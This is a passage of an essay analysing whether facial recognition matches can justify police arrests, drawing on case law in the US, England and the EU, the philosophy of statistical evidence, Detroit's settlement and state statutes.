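Nobody has shown that the match was wrong, and if the gun is the murder weapon, suppressing it would exclude strong evidence, whatever led the police to it. The argument for suppression is that judges cannot control searches if detectives choose which facts to show them. The rule does little for an innocent person whose home police search because of a false match, since there is usually nothing to suppress.

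A court can also suppress a witness's identification. Christopher Gatlin spent about 17 months in jail after police in the St. Louis area ran a facial recognition search on a blurred picture of a man in a hood and a medical mask. The assault victim had a brain injury and said repeatedly that he could not remember his attackers. In the lineup he first favored another man, and chose Gatlin only after an officer encouraged him to think about complexion and clothing. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* reports that a judge suppressed the identification in February 2024, after Gatlin's lawyer obtained body-camera video of the lineup. The judge objected to how the officers had conducted the lineup, and the charges ended the next month.

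### Older rulings on other signals

For decades, judges have dealt with signals from tips, dogs, number plates and sensors that may be wrong. Five rulings are especially relevant. They involve different police actions, which matters because a stop needs less evidence than a search or an arrest.

| Ruling | Signal | Police action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Florida v. J.L.* (Supreme Court, 2000) | Anonymous call that a young Black man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun | Stopped and frisked a 15-year-old who fitted the description, and found a gun | Unlawful; nothing supported the claim about the gun |
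| *Florida v. Harris* (Supreme Court, 2013) | A drugs dog's alert at the door of a truck | Searched the truck | Lawful; the dog had a good training record, and the driver had not discredited it |
| *Green v. San Francisco* (Ninth Circuit, 2014) | A plate reader's misreading of one digit | Stopped the driver at gunpoint and handcuffed her | A jury could find it unlawful; no officer had properly checked the plate |
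| *Kansas v. Glover* (Supreme Court, 2020) | Records showing that a pickup's owner had lost his driving licence | Stopped the pickup | Lawful; the deputy had no reason to think that somebody else was driving |
| *United States v. Rickmon* (Seventh Circuit, 2020) | A gunshot sensor's alert | Stopped a car leaving the street | Lawful; emergency calls and other circumstances supported the alert |

*J.L.* is the closest comparison for a face match that identifies the right person but provides no evidence of a crime. The caller's description led officers to the right boy, but anyone who saw him at the bus stop could have described his shirt, so its accuracy did not show that the caller knew about a hidden gun. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to relax the standard for tips about guns. It left open whether a greater danger, such as a bomb, might justify a search on less evidence. Unlike that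 call, an alert from a gun detection camera usually comes with a picture that officers can look at before they act.

In the gunshot case, the court upheld a stop that was based on much more than the sensor alert. At about 4:45 in the morning, an officer in Peoria, Illinois, drove towards the reported address within minutes of the alert. Callers had also reported shots, and the dispatcher had mentioned cars leaving. The officer stopped the only car he saw on the street, which was coming away from the scene. Two of the three judges thought that these facts together justified the stop, and the chief judge dissented. Even the majority doubted that a single sensor alert would have been enough. The ruling therefore gives little support to officers who stop people just for being near an alert.

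In *Green*, a camera on a police car misread the plate of Denise Green's burgundy Lexus as that of a stolen grey truck. The officers in the car could not read the blurred photograph, but they radioed the number to colleagues. A sergeant then stopped behind Green at a red light, close enough to read her plate, but did not check all of it because he assumed the other officers had. The appeals court refused him qualified immunity at that stage. It did not need a precedent about plate readers, because the law on stopping people without reasonable suspicion was already clear. Meredith applied much the same reasoning to facial recognition 12 years later.

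*Glover* held that a deputy who had run a correct plate could reasonably suspect the vehicle's owner of driving it without a valid licence, because owners often drive their own vehicles. The suspicion would have disappeared if he had known that the owner was in his sixties and seen a driver in her twenties. Justice Kagan, who agreed with the result, suggested that drivers in later cases could challenge such stops with figures on how often they turn out to be right. Police rarely publish such figures for face matches.

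Police who want to rely on a match alone would probably cite *Harris*, the only one of the five rulings that found probable cause. The Florida Supreme Court had required detailed records of how often a drug-detection dog was wrong in the field. The US Supreme Court rejected that requirement, partly because a dog that seems to be wrong may have smelled drugs that are no longer there. It considered controlled tests a better guide to a dog's reliability. If a genuine organisation has certified a dog after such tests, a judge can presume that its alert gives probable cause to search, unless the defendant produces evidence to the contrary.

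A prosecutor could make a similar argument about software with excellent test results. But the dog in *Harris* sniffed one truck that an officer had already stopped, and the driver was visibly nervous and had an open can of beer. A face search may compare a picture with those of millions of people whom nobody suspects, and that picture is often much worse than the ones used in the tests. Defendants in *Harris*'s position can also question the handler and the training records in court, but Reid could not have questioned "a credible source" in the same way.

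### Reasonable suspicion and *Bridges* in England and Wales

English police usually arrest without a warrant, so they cannot rely on a judge's earlier approval. They also have no equivalent of qualified immunity. If someone sues for false imprisonment, the police have to prove that the officer met the legal test for an arrest, including that the arrest was necessary.

The grounds for an arrest can still be limited. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), the House of Lords held that an officer may act on information from others, even if it later proves wrong, but not on a bare order from a superior. In *Castorina v Chief Constable of Surrey* (1988), the Court of Appeal upheld the arrest of a woman for a burglary at her former employer's premises, although the trial judge thought the officers should have made more inquiries first. Like American law, English law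 therefore does not generally require police to investigate every possible sign of innocence before an arrest. However, the arrest must also be necessary, so a wrongly matched person could argue, for example, that a phone call or a voluntary interview would have been enough.

The leading English judgment on facial recognition, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), concerns the scanning of crowds rather than an arrest. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected to the force's use of the technology in Cardiff, where he had been shopping in 2017 and protesting in 2018. The Court of Appeal ruled that the scanning was unlawful. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Its assessment of the effects on privacy was inadequate, and it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased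 by race or sex. The court did not rule that live facial recognition was unlawful in itself, and it thought the benefits of these two deployments had outweighed the small intrusion on Bridges.

Police responded with more detailed rules and more testing. The College of Policing published national guidance on live facial recognition in 2022, and the National Physical Laboratory tested the software for differences between groups. In 2026 the High Court rejected the challenge by Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, finding that the Metropolitan Police's newer policy set sufficient limits.

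These judgments determine when police may scan a crowd, but not how much an alert proves about the person who triggers it. If Alvi Choudhury sued over his arrest in Southampton, Thames Valley Police would have to defend it under the ordinary law. The force could argue that officers compared the pictures and honestly thought they showed the same man. Choudhury could reply that the resemblance was too weak to be a reasonable ground, and that an officer could have asked him where he had been before deciding an arrest was necessary.

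## Could a more accurate classifier justify an arrest by itself?

The rulings so far mostly concern detectives who checked very little or were vague about how they got a suspect's name. They don't settle what should happen when the software is very accurate and the detective is honest about using it. If matches were right 95 times out of 100, a rule against arresting anyone on a match alone would sometimes leave a robber free while police looked for more evidence, even though they already had nearly enough.

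### The argument from accuracy

The case for allowing such an arrest has four steps:

1. An arrest requires only a fair probability that the person committed the crime.
2. A sufficiently accurate classifier can supply that probability.
3. Courts already allow arrests on the word of one eyewitness, and eyewitnesses are often wrong.
4. A match from such a classifier should therefore be enough for an arrest.

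Cuellar and colleagues seem open to this conclusion. They hope that better knowledge of error rates will help police determine the proper use of a match, for example as an investigative lead or as probable cause. They add that an accurate algorithm is not enough, because the results also depend on how people use it.

Probable cause is a modest standard, and the US Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to put a number on it (Selbst, 2017, *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*). In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found crack cocaine and about $700 in a car carrying three men. None would say who owned the drugs, so the officers arrested all three. Pringle, one of the three, argued that each man was only 33 percent likely to be the owner. The Court upheld his arrest because the officers could reasonably infer that the men were dealing together. Brennan-Marquez (2017) notes in *Plausible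 Cause* that this reasoning let the Court avoid deciding whether a one-in-three chance alone would have been enough.

### From an accurate system to a reliable match

Showing that an accurate classifier can supply the probability needed for an arrest is harder, because good results on test pictures do not measure how often the matches police act on are right. Jones reports a rough estimate by Detroit's police chief in 2020 that the city's system misidentified suspects in 96 percent of cases. The best algorithms at the time already made few mistakes on good mugshots.

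Even a measured success rate is only an average. Suppose that 90 percent of a department's matches are right, but 99 percent are right for sharp pictures and only 40 percent for blurred ones. The average then greatly overstates the chance that a match from a blurred picture is right. Selbst makes a similar point about an imaginary tool that gives an address an 80 percent chance of containing drugs. If the tool's model takes account of whether an address is a house or a flat, adding that fact will raise or lower the 80 percent. A candidate's distance from the crime should likewise change the odds that a face match is right.

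As the earlier calculations showed, the same score is also far weaker evidence against a stranger from a gallery of 40 million than against a man police already suspect.

Better software makes a correct match more likely, but it cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded. If a hundred men could have produced the same blurred picture, no classifier can identify which of them it shows. Better software also would not have prevented the Jacksonville arrest over copied photographs, because that match was correct.

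The argument for arresting someone on a match alone is strongest when a clear video shows the crime itself, the gallery photograph is recent, and the threshold produces almost no false matches in searches of that size with similar pictures. The video would leave little doubt about what the person did, so the police would mainly need to identify the person. A match could well establish a fair probability that the person it identified committed the crime, and it would be strange to deny this just because a computer made the comparison.

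### Eyewitnesses as a precedent

The law's acceptance of one weak kind of evidence is a poor reason to accept another. It seems inconsistent to let police arrest someone on a stranger's shaky memory but not on a more reliable comparison of two photographs, though courts could also remove the inconsistency by demanding more from witnesses.

A witness can often describe the crime as well as identify a face, and a detective can ask how far away the witness was standing or whether they had seen the man before. A mistaken witness also usually accuses only one person, while a classifier's errors add up over thousands of searches. Florida's system runs 8,000 searches a month. If half of them produced a match, police arrested someone on every match, and 10 percent of the matches were wrong, there would be 400 wrongful arrests a month.

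### The gatecrasher problem

Some philosophers think a high probability may not be enough, even if everyone agrees on the number. In their standard example, 1,000 people are at a stadium event, and 990 of them got in without paying. John is one of the 1,000, and nothing else is known about him. He is 99 percent likely to be a gatecrasher, but most people think a court should not convict him on that figure alone. They would accept a video of someone who looks like John climbing the fence, even if such videos are also wrong 1 percent of the time.

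The figure for the crowd is called bare statistical evidence. Courts have not always rejected it. An American court once held the rental company Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90 percent of such trucks. But the case was civil, with a lower standard of proof and no threat of prison.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that bare statistics lack a causal link to the individual. If John climbed the fence, that explains why he appears on the video, but not why 989 other people failed to pay. A court that convicts him on the crowd figure may be right, but only by luck. But Thomson accepts that statistics about an employer's workforce can be evidence of discrimination against one applicant, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the statistics and the rejection.

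Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) propose a different test, sensitivity, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not hold it if it were false. If John had bought a ticket, the video would probably not show him on the fence, so a court would not convict him. But the crowd figure would be the same, so a court that relied on it would still convict him.

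They do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their children to live under, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think that preferring the first would fetishize knowledge. They distrust bare statistics for a practical reason. If a court will convict John whether or not he pays, the law gives him no reason to buy a ticket.

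The incentive problem is milder for face matches. A robber makes a match more likely by robbing a shop in front of a camera, so the threat of arrest still gives him a reason not to rob it. But an innocent man who looks like the robber can do nothing to reduce his risk.

These arguments are all about verdicts, and an arrest requires much less evidence. The police might even defend arresting John as a way to find out whether he has a ticket, although they could ask him to show it instead.

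### Is a face match a statistic or a trace?

A face match seems much more like the video than like the crowd figure. If the man in the gallery robbed the shop, his face caused the camera image, which in turn caused the match. The match is also fairly sensitive, because if he had stayed at home, the camera would have filmed somebody else, and a search for that person would have been very unlikely to pick him out of 40 million people. Enoch and colleagues defend DNA evidence in the same way, arguing that if the suspect had not committed the crime, police would probably not have found his DNA at the scene.

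The other answer is that the camera recorded a trace of somebody with a certain face, and statistics are needed to link that face to a particular person. Thomson gives an example that fits almost exactly, in which a witness sees a bald, very tall, left-handed man with one leg commit a murder. One man in 10 million has all four features, and so does the defendant, Mullins. But among a billion men there would be about 100 like him, so without other evidence the chance that he is the killer is only 1 percent. The witness has given individual evidence against a man with those features, but not yet against Mullins.

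Thomson then adds a fifth feature, a single eye in the middle of the forehead, which is so rare that Mullins is almost certainly the only man alive with all five. The testimony is now evidence against him individually. By the same reasoning, a classifier that could tell one face from every other would make a match individual evidence. With ordinary classifiers and shop footage, a match falls somewhere between the two versions of the Mullins case, and police often do not know how many other people would also match.

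A search that only ranks faces does worse on sensitivity, because police who arrest whoever ranks first would arrest someone even if the culprit were not in the gallery. The legal scholar Michael Pardo argues that the law should care about "safety", which roughly means that a belief could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their sensitivity test against his argument in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*. A match can fail Pardo's test when the gallery contains several close look-alikes, because a slightly different camera angle might have put another man first.

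I think both answers are partly right, because the match is a trace, but its strength as evidence depends on how many other people could have left it.

### DNA and fingerprints

Police and courts treat DNA and fingerprint matches as stronger evidence than face matches. For DNA, this is mainly because chance matches are much rarer. British laboratories commonly report the chance that an unrelated person would share a full DNA profile as one in a billion, a cautious figure. At that rate, searching a database of 40 million people would produce an average of 0.04 chance matches, compared with 40 in the earlier face search example. A witness or a video can also test a DNA or fingerprint match, because neither kind of match depends on the suspect's looks.

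A DNA hit can still mislead. The person identified may have touched the object on another day, and a partial profile may fit many people. In 1999 English police arrested Raymond Easton for a burglary about 200 miles from his home after a database search matched his DNA at six points. The reported odds against a chance match were 37 million to one. Easton had advanced Parkinson's disease, and a later test at ten points cleared him. American police normally use a database hit to get a fresh sample from the suspect, so that a laboratory can repeat the comparison.

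Fingerprint matching depends more on human judgment, and its best-known failure began with a very large search. After bombs killed about 200 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spanish police sent the FBI a fingerprint from a bag of detonators. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2006) reports that the FBI searched millions of prints and got 20 candidates. Ouhnane Daoud, who had left the print, was not in the database, but Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, was. An FBI examiner concluded that the print was Mayfield's, a second examiner verified this, and their unit chief agreed.

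Mayfield's fingerprint really did resemble Daoud's. Ten of the points that the examiners used to identify Mayfield later helped the FBI identify Daoud. The Office of the Inspector General considered this degree of similarity extremely unusual, but warned that a powerful search of a huge database is well suited to finding such similar prints from different people.

After finding the ten points, the examiners began to think they saw features in the blurry print that were visible only in Mayfield's prints. They believed that at least 15 points agreed, so even the 12-point minimum used in some countries might not have stopped them. The upper left part of the print did not fit Mayfield's finger at all, and they explained it as a separate touch. The FBI at first blamed the digital copy it had received, but the Inspector General found that its quality had not caused the error.

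On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish laboratory had found no match, but replied that it was "absolutely confident". By then the examiners knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute, which probably made them slower to reconsider. Although the investigation had found nothing that specifically linked him to the attacks, the FBI arrested him on 6 May as a material witness, someone whose testimony may be important to a case. On 19 May an independent expert appointed by the court agreed that the print was Mayfield's. Spanish police told the FBI the same day that it was Daoud's, and Mayfield went home on 20 May.

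Although one notorious mistake does not make fingerprints unreliable, four trained people approved this match, and a detective might reasonably have considered it better evidence than any face match. Close look-alikes are also much more common among faces than among fingerprints.

### How sure should police be before they act?

The probability that police need depends on what they plan to do. Suppose that acting against an innocent person causes a certain amount of harm, and that acting against the right person brings a certain benefit. If *p* is the probability that they have the right person, the expected benefit is *p* × benefit and the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × harm. Acting does more good than harm only if:

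*p* > harm / (harm + benefit)

Thomson similarly argues that the worse a mistake would be, compared with failing to act, the surer people need to be before they may claim to know something.

The table uses invented values and keeps the benefit the same so that only the harm changes.

| Action | Harm if the person is innocent | Benefit if it is the right person | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
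| Phone call to ask where he was | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Stop in the street | 25 | 50 | 33% |
| Armed arrest | 200 | 50 | 80% |

People will disagree about these values. If the suspect is likely to kill someone tonight, the benefit of an armed arrest might be 200, which lowers the required probability to 50 percent. If the arrest would take place in front of his children, the harm might be 450, which raises the required probability to 90 percent. An arrest can also be lawful without passing this test, because probable cause may require less than 80 percent.

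The rule compares acting with doing nothing, but police can usually check first. Suppose they are 90 percent sure they have identified the right man. An immediate armed arrest has an expected value of 25 (0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200). Suppose also that a day of phone calls would clear four out of five innocent people and no guilty ones, but would reduce the benefit of catching the right man from 50 to 45, because he might hide evidence. Checking first then has an expected value of 36.5 (0.9 × 45 − 0.02 × 200), leaving aside the small cost of the calls. With these values, an immediate arrest is the better choice only if police are more than 97 percent sure.

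The main practical weakness of the argument from accuracy is that a match can be good enough to justify an arrest when the only alternative is to do nothing, but not good enough to justify making the arrest without a phone call first. If a day's delay would reduce the benefit from 50 to 10, the threshold for acting on the match alone falls from 97 to 80 percent. Urgency can therefore justify an immediate arrest, but most of the people in the known wrongful-arrest cases were suspected of crimes that were already weeks or months old.

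The rule also doesn't account for who is harmed. The whole public benefits when police catch a robber, but mistakes harm the people who look like suspects. Someone whose face often produces false matches could be arrested several times, and each arrest would satisfy the rule.

### Must an officer be able to give reasons?

Brennan-Marquez has an objection that does not depend on error rates. He imagines a "Contraband Detector" that uses more than 100 variables to pick out homes with illegal weapons and is right 80 percent of the time. It displays only an address. Police ask a judge for a search warrant with the tool's success rate as their only evidence. He argues that the judge should refuse because police must be able to explain why the facts suggest a crime. The judge needs that explanation in order to weigh it against an innocent one and check that it respects other legal values, and a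 success rate does not provide it.

One objection is that officers already rely on instruments they don't understand: a traffic officer can stop a speeding driver without knowing how a radar gun works. Brennan-Marquez accepts this, but says that even a radar reading is never sufficient without attention to the surrounding facts. The officer can see the car and the road, and may notice that the reading makes no sense. He reads *Harris*, the ruling on drugs dogs, the same way: an alert usually justifies a search, but not if the circumstances suggest that the dog was wrong.

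Selbst thinks the Contraband Detector is too mysterious to be a fair example. Engineers can explain what data they used to build a system, and testers can change the inputs and see how the results change, even if nobody can follow every calculation. He agrees that "the data says so" is a poor explanation, but he thinks the useful question is what kind of explanation the law requires.

A judge assessing a face match would benefit from knowing how many people the search covered, how often matches from similar pictures are correct, and what else connects the suspect to the crime. An explanation of how the software turns a face into numbers would help little. A detective can provide the more useful information without understanding the algorithm, but not with only a name and a score.

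Requiring police to give reasons for an arrest would be hard to defend if it led them to arrest more innocent people. For much the same reason, Enoch and colleagues would choose the more accurate legal system for their children. In the cases described here, though, requiring reasons would probably have made arrests more accurate. The detective in Robert Dillon's case, for example, would have had to explain how a man from Fort Myers could be a regular customer in Jacksonville Beach.

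## Which rules keep a match from serving as authority, and do they work?

At least 15 American states restrict or regulate police use of facial recognition, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news organisation, and many police departments have their own rules. Most of these rules are meant to make officers find evidence besides the match before they act, but the weaker ones let officers decide what kind of evidence qualifies.

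### Policies that call a match a lead

Several of the departments behind known wrongful arrests already had a rule that a match is only a lead. Florence, Kentucky, had one when Detective Ryan Kilmer sought Alain Vizcay Osorio's arrest, as did Jacksonville Beach when a detective sought Robert Dillon's. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, also does not accept a match as probable cause. Yet his officers arrested a supermarket manager because a sex offender had copied the manager's photographs, and they sought Jalil Richardson's arrest after a match and a lineup.

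Detroit's policy did more than warn officers. The city's Board of Police Commissioners approved it in 2019, after the department had used facial recognition for almost two years without a policy. It limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, and required an analyst to verify each match before a supervisor approved it. The policy barred arrests based solely on a match, and officers who misused the software could lose their jobs. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the department said its policy included three independent sign-offs. These rules did not prevent Detroit police from arresting Porcha Woodruff in February 2023.

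The Detroit police who arrested Porcha Woodruff probably hadn't broken the rule against relying solely on a match, because the victim had picked her from a lineup. Such a rule requires a detective to add one more piece of evidence, and almost anything qualifies, including a lineup based on the match or the detective's own comparison of the same two faces.

A bill analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee would also stop officers from using a match as the sole basis for an arrest or search, and stop judges from granting a warrant based solely on one. I doubt it would have helped Osorio, because Kilmer could have pointed to his own comparison of the pictures, and a judge cannot apply the rule to a warrant application that mentions only "investigative tools".

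Enforcement is even harder when one agency runs the search and another makes the arrest. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office insists on independent investigation, but 221 agencies have access to its database, according to Biometric Update. The office called failures to investigate "a people problem". It doesn't supervise most of the database's users, though it could presumably cut off agencies that ignore the rule.

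Lead-only policies may still have stopped some wrongful arrests. If a detective reads the warning, checks the candidate's alibi and rules him out, the case never becomes public. But departments with such policies have made the same mistakes as Fargo, which had no policy.

### The Detroit settlement

Robert Williams's lawsuit ended in June 2024. Detroit paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and accepted new rules that a federal court can enforce for four years.

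The most important rule closes the gap left by rules against relying "solely" on a match. Under the terms in the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024), a match and a lineup together can never be enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document other evidence that establishes probable cause without either of them, and two supervisors must sign. Police cannot hold a lineup until they have independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime.

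Detroit had started to change its rules before the settlement. In August 2023, after Woodruff sued, police chief James White banned pictures found by facial recognition from lineups and said two captains would review arrest warrants in such cases, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported. White also wanted other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime. A police chief or a successor can withdraw such rules, but under the settlement the department may not weaken the protections while the court supervises it.

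The table applies the main terms to two earlier Detroit arrests.

| Term of the settlement | Robert Williams | Porcha Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| No lineup without independent evidence | Would have prevented the lineup | Would probably have prevented the lineup |
| No warrant based on a match and a lineup | Would have prevented the warrant | Would probably have prevented the warrant |
| No use of the matched photograph in the lineup | Police would have needed another picture of him | No change, because police used a different picture |
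| Record of the candidate's other gallery pictures that the search missed | Would have shown that his current licence photograph was on neither list | Unclear which other pictures the gallery held |

The demand for other evidence provides most of the protection. The rule about photographs achieves little by itself, since a look-alike still looks like the culprit in another picture. The settlement also sensibly requires officers to show lineup pictures one at a time, record the witness's confidence and keep quiet about the match. But students in the Notre Dame experiment also saw one picture at a time, and still picked the look-alike drawn from the largest gallery in a fifth of lineups.

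### What happened to Detroit's searches

Detroit police ran about 100 facial recognition searches in 2023 and 28 in 2024. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists nine in 2025, up to 28 December. Three concerned murders, three robberies and three aggravated assaults. Only one of the nine produced a lead. The department counted no violations of its policy.

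The department attributes the decline to the new rules, and the timing fits. The cost of software does not explain the decline well, because the department stopped paying for its own in 2022 and still ran about 100 searches in 2023, presumably through the state police.

It is less clear why a rule about lineups and warrants would reduce searches, since detectives are still allowed to search for a name and investigate it. Perhaps the extra forms put them off. Or they may have valued a match mainly because it led quickly to a lineup and a warrant, and had much less use for a name they had to investigate. If so, the fall in searches is good evidence that the rule changed how detectives used matches.

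The share of searches that produced something useful also fell. In 2020, 60 percent of the department's 115 requests resulted in a possible match, compared with one lead from nine searches in 2025. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, although the department may have counted "possible matches" and "leads" differently. Reviewers may have become stricter, or detectives may have saved the software for cases where nothing else had worked, possibly with worse pictures.

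None of this shows that each search is now safer. Detroit's three known wrongful arrests all came before the settlement, but such arrests were rare even then. If the department ran about 100 searches a year from 2019 to 2023, there was about one known wrongful arrest per 170 searches. At that rate, the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 would lead to 0.2 wrongful arrests on average, even under the old rules. Many wrongful arrests also take years to become public.

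The audit required by the settlement could provide better evidence. The department must review every case since 22 February 2017 (Acker and O'Hara, 2023, *Williams v. City of Detroit*) in which it used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. If the only evidence was a match, or a match and a lineup, it must tell the prosecutor. This could matter a great deal to people who were convicted. The ACLU lawyer Phil Mayor told ABC News that defendants in such cases often face heavy pressure to plead guilty.

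A department spokesperson told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that the audit was complete but could not immediately summarise its findings. The department also said it had no statistics on how often facial recognition had led to an arrest or conviction. A review of every warrant since 2017 should have produced at least part of that count.

### State laws on lineups and warrants

Indiana has turned one of Detroit's rules into state law. Under the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026), police who identify a suspect with facial recognition may not hold a lineup unless "other evidence" supports a belief that the suspect committed the crime. The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025).

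Argueta and colleagues, who ran the Notre Dame experiment, think that a law like this might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. They name nine in which a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup after a search. In Dillon's case, for example, the detective had only the match when another officer showed the restaurant manager six photographs. Under Indiana's rule, the detective would first have needed other evidence, such as the order records from the restaurant's app.

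But "other evidence" is a looser standard than Detroit's "independent and reliable" evidence. A detective might argue that living nearby or an old theft conviction counts. The rule also covers only lineups, so it would not have protected Osorio, whom no witness identified.

Indiana's law should make the lineup itself somewhat fairer. According to The Indiana Lawyer, fillers must generally resemble the witness's description of the culprit, whereas police often choose fillers who look like the suspect. But a description may include only a beard, an age and a build, while the software selected the suspect for his whole face, so he may well still be the closest match in the lineup.

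The penalty for ignoring the law is mild. Under a neighbouring section of the Indiana Code (2026), a defendant can use evidence that police broke the rules to support a claim that the witness was mistaken. That helps at trial, months after the arrest. The same section lets police use an alternative procedure, approved by the state's law enforcement training board, when the normal one is impossible or impracticable.

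Maryland's statute, in force since October 2024, deals more directly with arrests. A match can contribute to probable cause only if additional, independently obtained evidence supports it. The statute also limits the crimes for which police may run facial recognition searches. The ACLU of Maryland considers the technology inappropriate for policing, but after the law passed it wrote to the state police to propose minimum protections.

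It is uncertain how much Maryland's law would have helped Kimberlee Williams, because the bank's investigator told police in only one of three counties that her name came from facial recognition. The law would at least have covered that county, but police in the other two could easily have missed a rule about police searches because they didn't know that a search had taken place.

A 2022 Virginia law forbids police to include a facial recognition match in an application for an arrest or search warrant, though a defendant may use one to show innocence. Police therefore have to establish probable cause with other evidence. If that evidence is a lineup, the judge reads that a witness picked out the suspect but learns nothing about the search that put him there. Without a limit on lineups, Virginia's rule can make weak evidence look stronger.

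New Jersey is at an earlier stage. *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026) describes two bills that lawmakers discussed in October. One would have the attorney general study how police use facial recognition, assess its accuracy and recommend a statewide policy. The other deals with AI-written police reports. Neither would restrict warrants. *License Plate Tracking and Police AI* (Migueis, 2026) lists facial recognition and arrest warrants among the topics lawmakers were considering that month.

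### Confirmation by two people

The European Union relies partly on human review. Its AI Act of 2024 requires at least two competent people to separately verify any remote identification, including one made by searching stored shop video, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police from this requirement if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

Two reviewers are better than one, especially if neither knows what the other decided. But in Woodruff's case, three people approved the wrong woman's picture. The EU's two-reviewer rule might have helped Williams more, since a single analyst picked him.

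The Act also bars police from relying solely on the output of such a system to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. This rule repeats Detroit's 2019 policy and has the same weakness, because police could argue that the decision rested on the judgment of the two reviewers.

A further rule requires police to get approval within 48 hours from a court or another independent authority when they search recorded footage for a particular suspect. The rule does not apply when police first identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to an offence. That exemption would cover most of the searches that led to the known wrongful arrests, since police had a picture from the crime and wanted a name. Jorgensen and colleagues note that critics find the Act's law enforcement exceptions broad enough to permit many of the practices it seems to restrict.

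The Act is stricter about live facial recognition in public places. It forbids police to use the technology except for a few purposes, such as finding kidnapping victims, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or locating people suspected of listed serious crimes. That ban has applied since February 2025. The two-person rule and the other duties for recorded footage were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone them to December 2027.

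Britain, outside the EU, has no comparable statute. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a legal framework, covering which uses should be lawful, who should authorise them and what powers a new regulator should have.

Britain's existing regulators have limited influence. The Equality and Human Rights Commission argued in August 2025 that the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition was unlawful, but the High Court upheld the policy in April 2026. Police forces also do not have to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use, although central government departments do. Jorgensen and colleagues found only two such records from forces as of 2025.

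A British law would help people like Alvi Choudhury most if it covered arrests as well as cameras. Thames Valley officers had compared his picture with the suspect's before they arrested him, so requiring human review would have changed nothing. If they had needed to find independent evidence first, they would have had a reason to ask where he had been.

### Telling defendants about the search

Disclosure can expose a bad match after an arrest. In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court decided *State v. Tybear Miles*, one of the first rulings of its kind from a state supreme court.

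Ahmad McPherson was shot dead in Jersey City in June 2021. A confidential informant who had not seen the shooting watched video recorded two blocks away, recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy" and gave police the man's Instagram username. An officer ran the profile picture through a facial recognition system, which produced Tybear Miles's name. Miles's sister and former girlfriend later recognised him in other footage from before the shooting.

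Those identifications are much stronger evidence than a stranger's choice from a lineup, so the match may well be correct. But no video showed the shooting and no witness named Miles as the gunman, so even a correct match would not establish that he committed the crime.

Prosecutors argued that they didn't have to disclose much about the search because it was only an "investigatory tool" and they would not use it at trial. That label is supposed to protect suspects, but prosecutors used it to justify secrecy. Without disclosure, a defendant can't find out whether police treated the search result as more than a lead.

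The court unanimously rejected the argument. Prosecutors must explain which tools and materials police used and how police used them. The court expects this to be the minimum in most cases. The information could help a defendant challenge the investigation or the witnesses, or suggest that somebody else was guilty. For now, Miles cannot get the software's source code, because he has not yet shown that he needs it.

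I think the court was right to put the records of the search ahead of the source code. Prosecutors had already handed over four pages, which showed two searches with ten candidates each. Miles came eighth in one search, while five pictures of him took the first five places in the other. A defence lawyer can make good use of that difference without reading any code, for example by asking whether police ran the two searches with different pictures and who the seven men ahead of Miles were.

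Disclosure fails if nobody kept the records. The New Jersey State Police had no record of any search in Miles's case, and the state's public defender said it was very unclear where the results had come from. In Francisco Arteaga's earlier case, which established a right to 13 kinds of information about a search, prosecutors said they could not supply the details, largely because another state had made the match, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). Arteaga had by then spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial.

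Another limit of the *Miles* ruling is that it binds only New Jersey. Detroit's settlement requires police to give the prosecutor the search forms whenever anyone is charged in a case that involved facial recognition. This includes cases in which police searched for one person and charged another, so a defendant could learn that the software had pointed to somebody else.

### Telling the judge before the arrest

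A defendant learns about the search too late to prevent the arrest. Kimberlee Williams and Christopher Gatlin were already in jail by the time they could have used such records. The judge needs the information before deciding on the warrant.

A useful warrant application would state that police used facial recognition, how many faces the software searched, where the suspect ranked and how good the picture was. It would also list the checks that did not support the match. In Dillon's case, the judge would have learned about the poor picture, the plate-reader results and the manager's "regular customer" remark. The judge might still have signed, since judges are busy and many warrants are urgent. But this one was not urgent, and the judge would have had good reasons to send the detective back for the order records.

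None of the rules described so far guarantees that a judge sees all this. Detroit's detectives must document their independent evidence, but the settlement summary mentions supervisors and prosecutors, not judges, as readers of that paperwork. Virginia's rule keeps the match out of the application.

### Logs and outside audits

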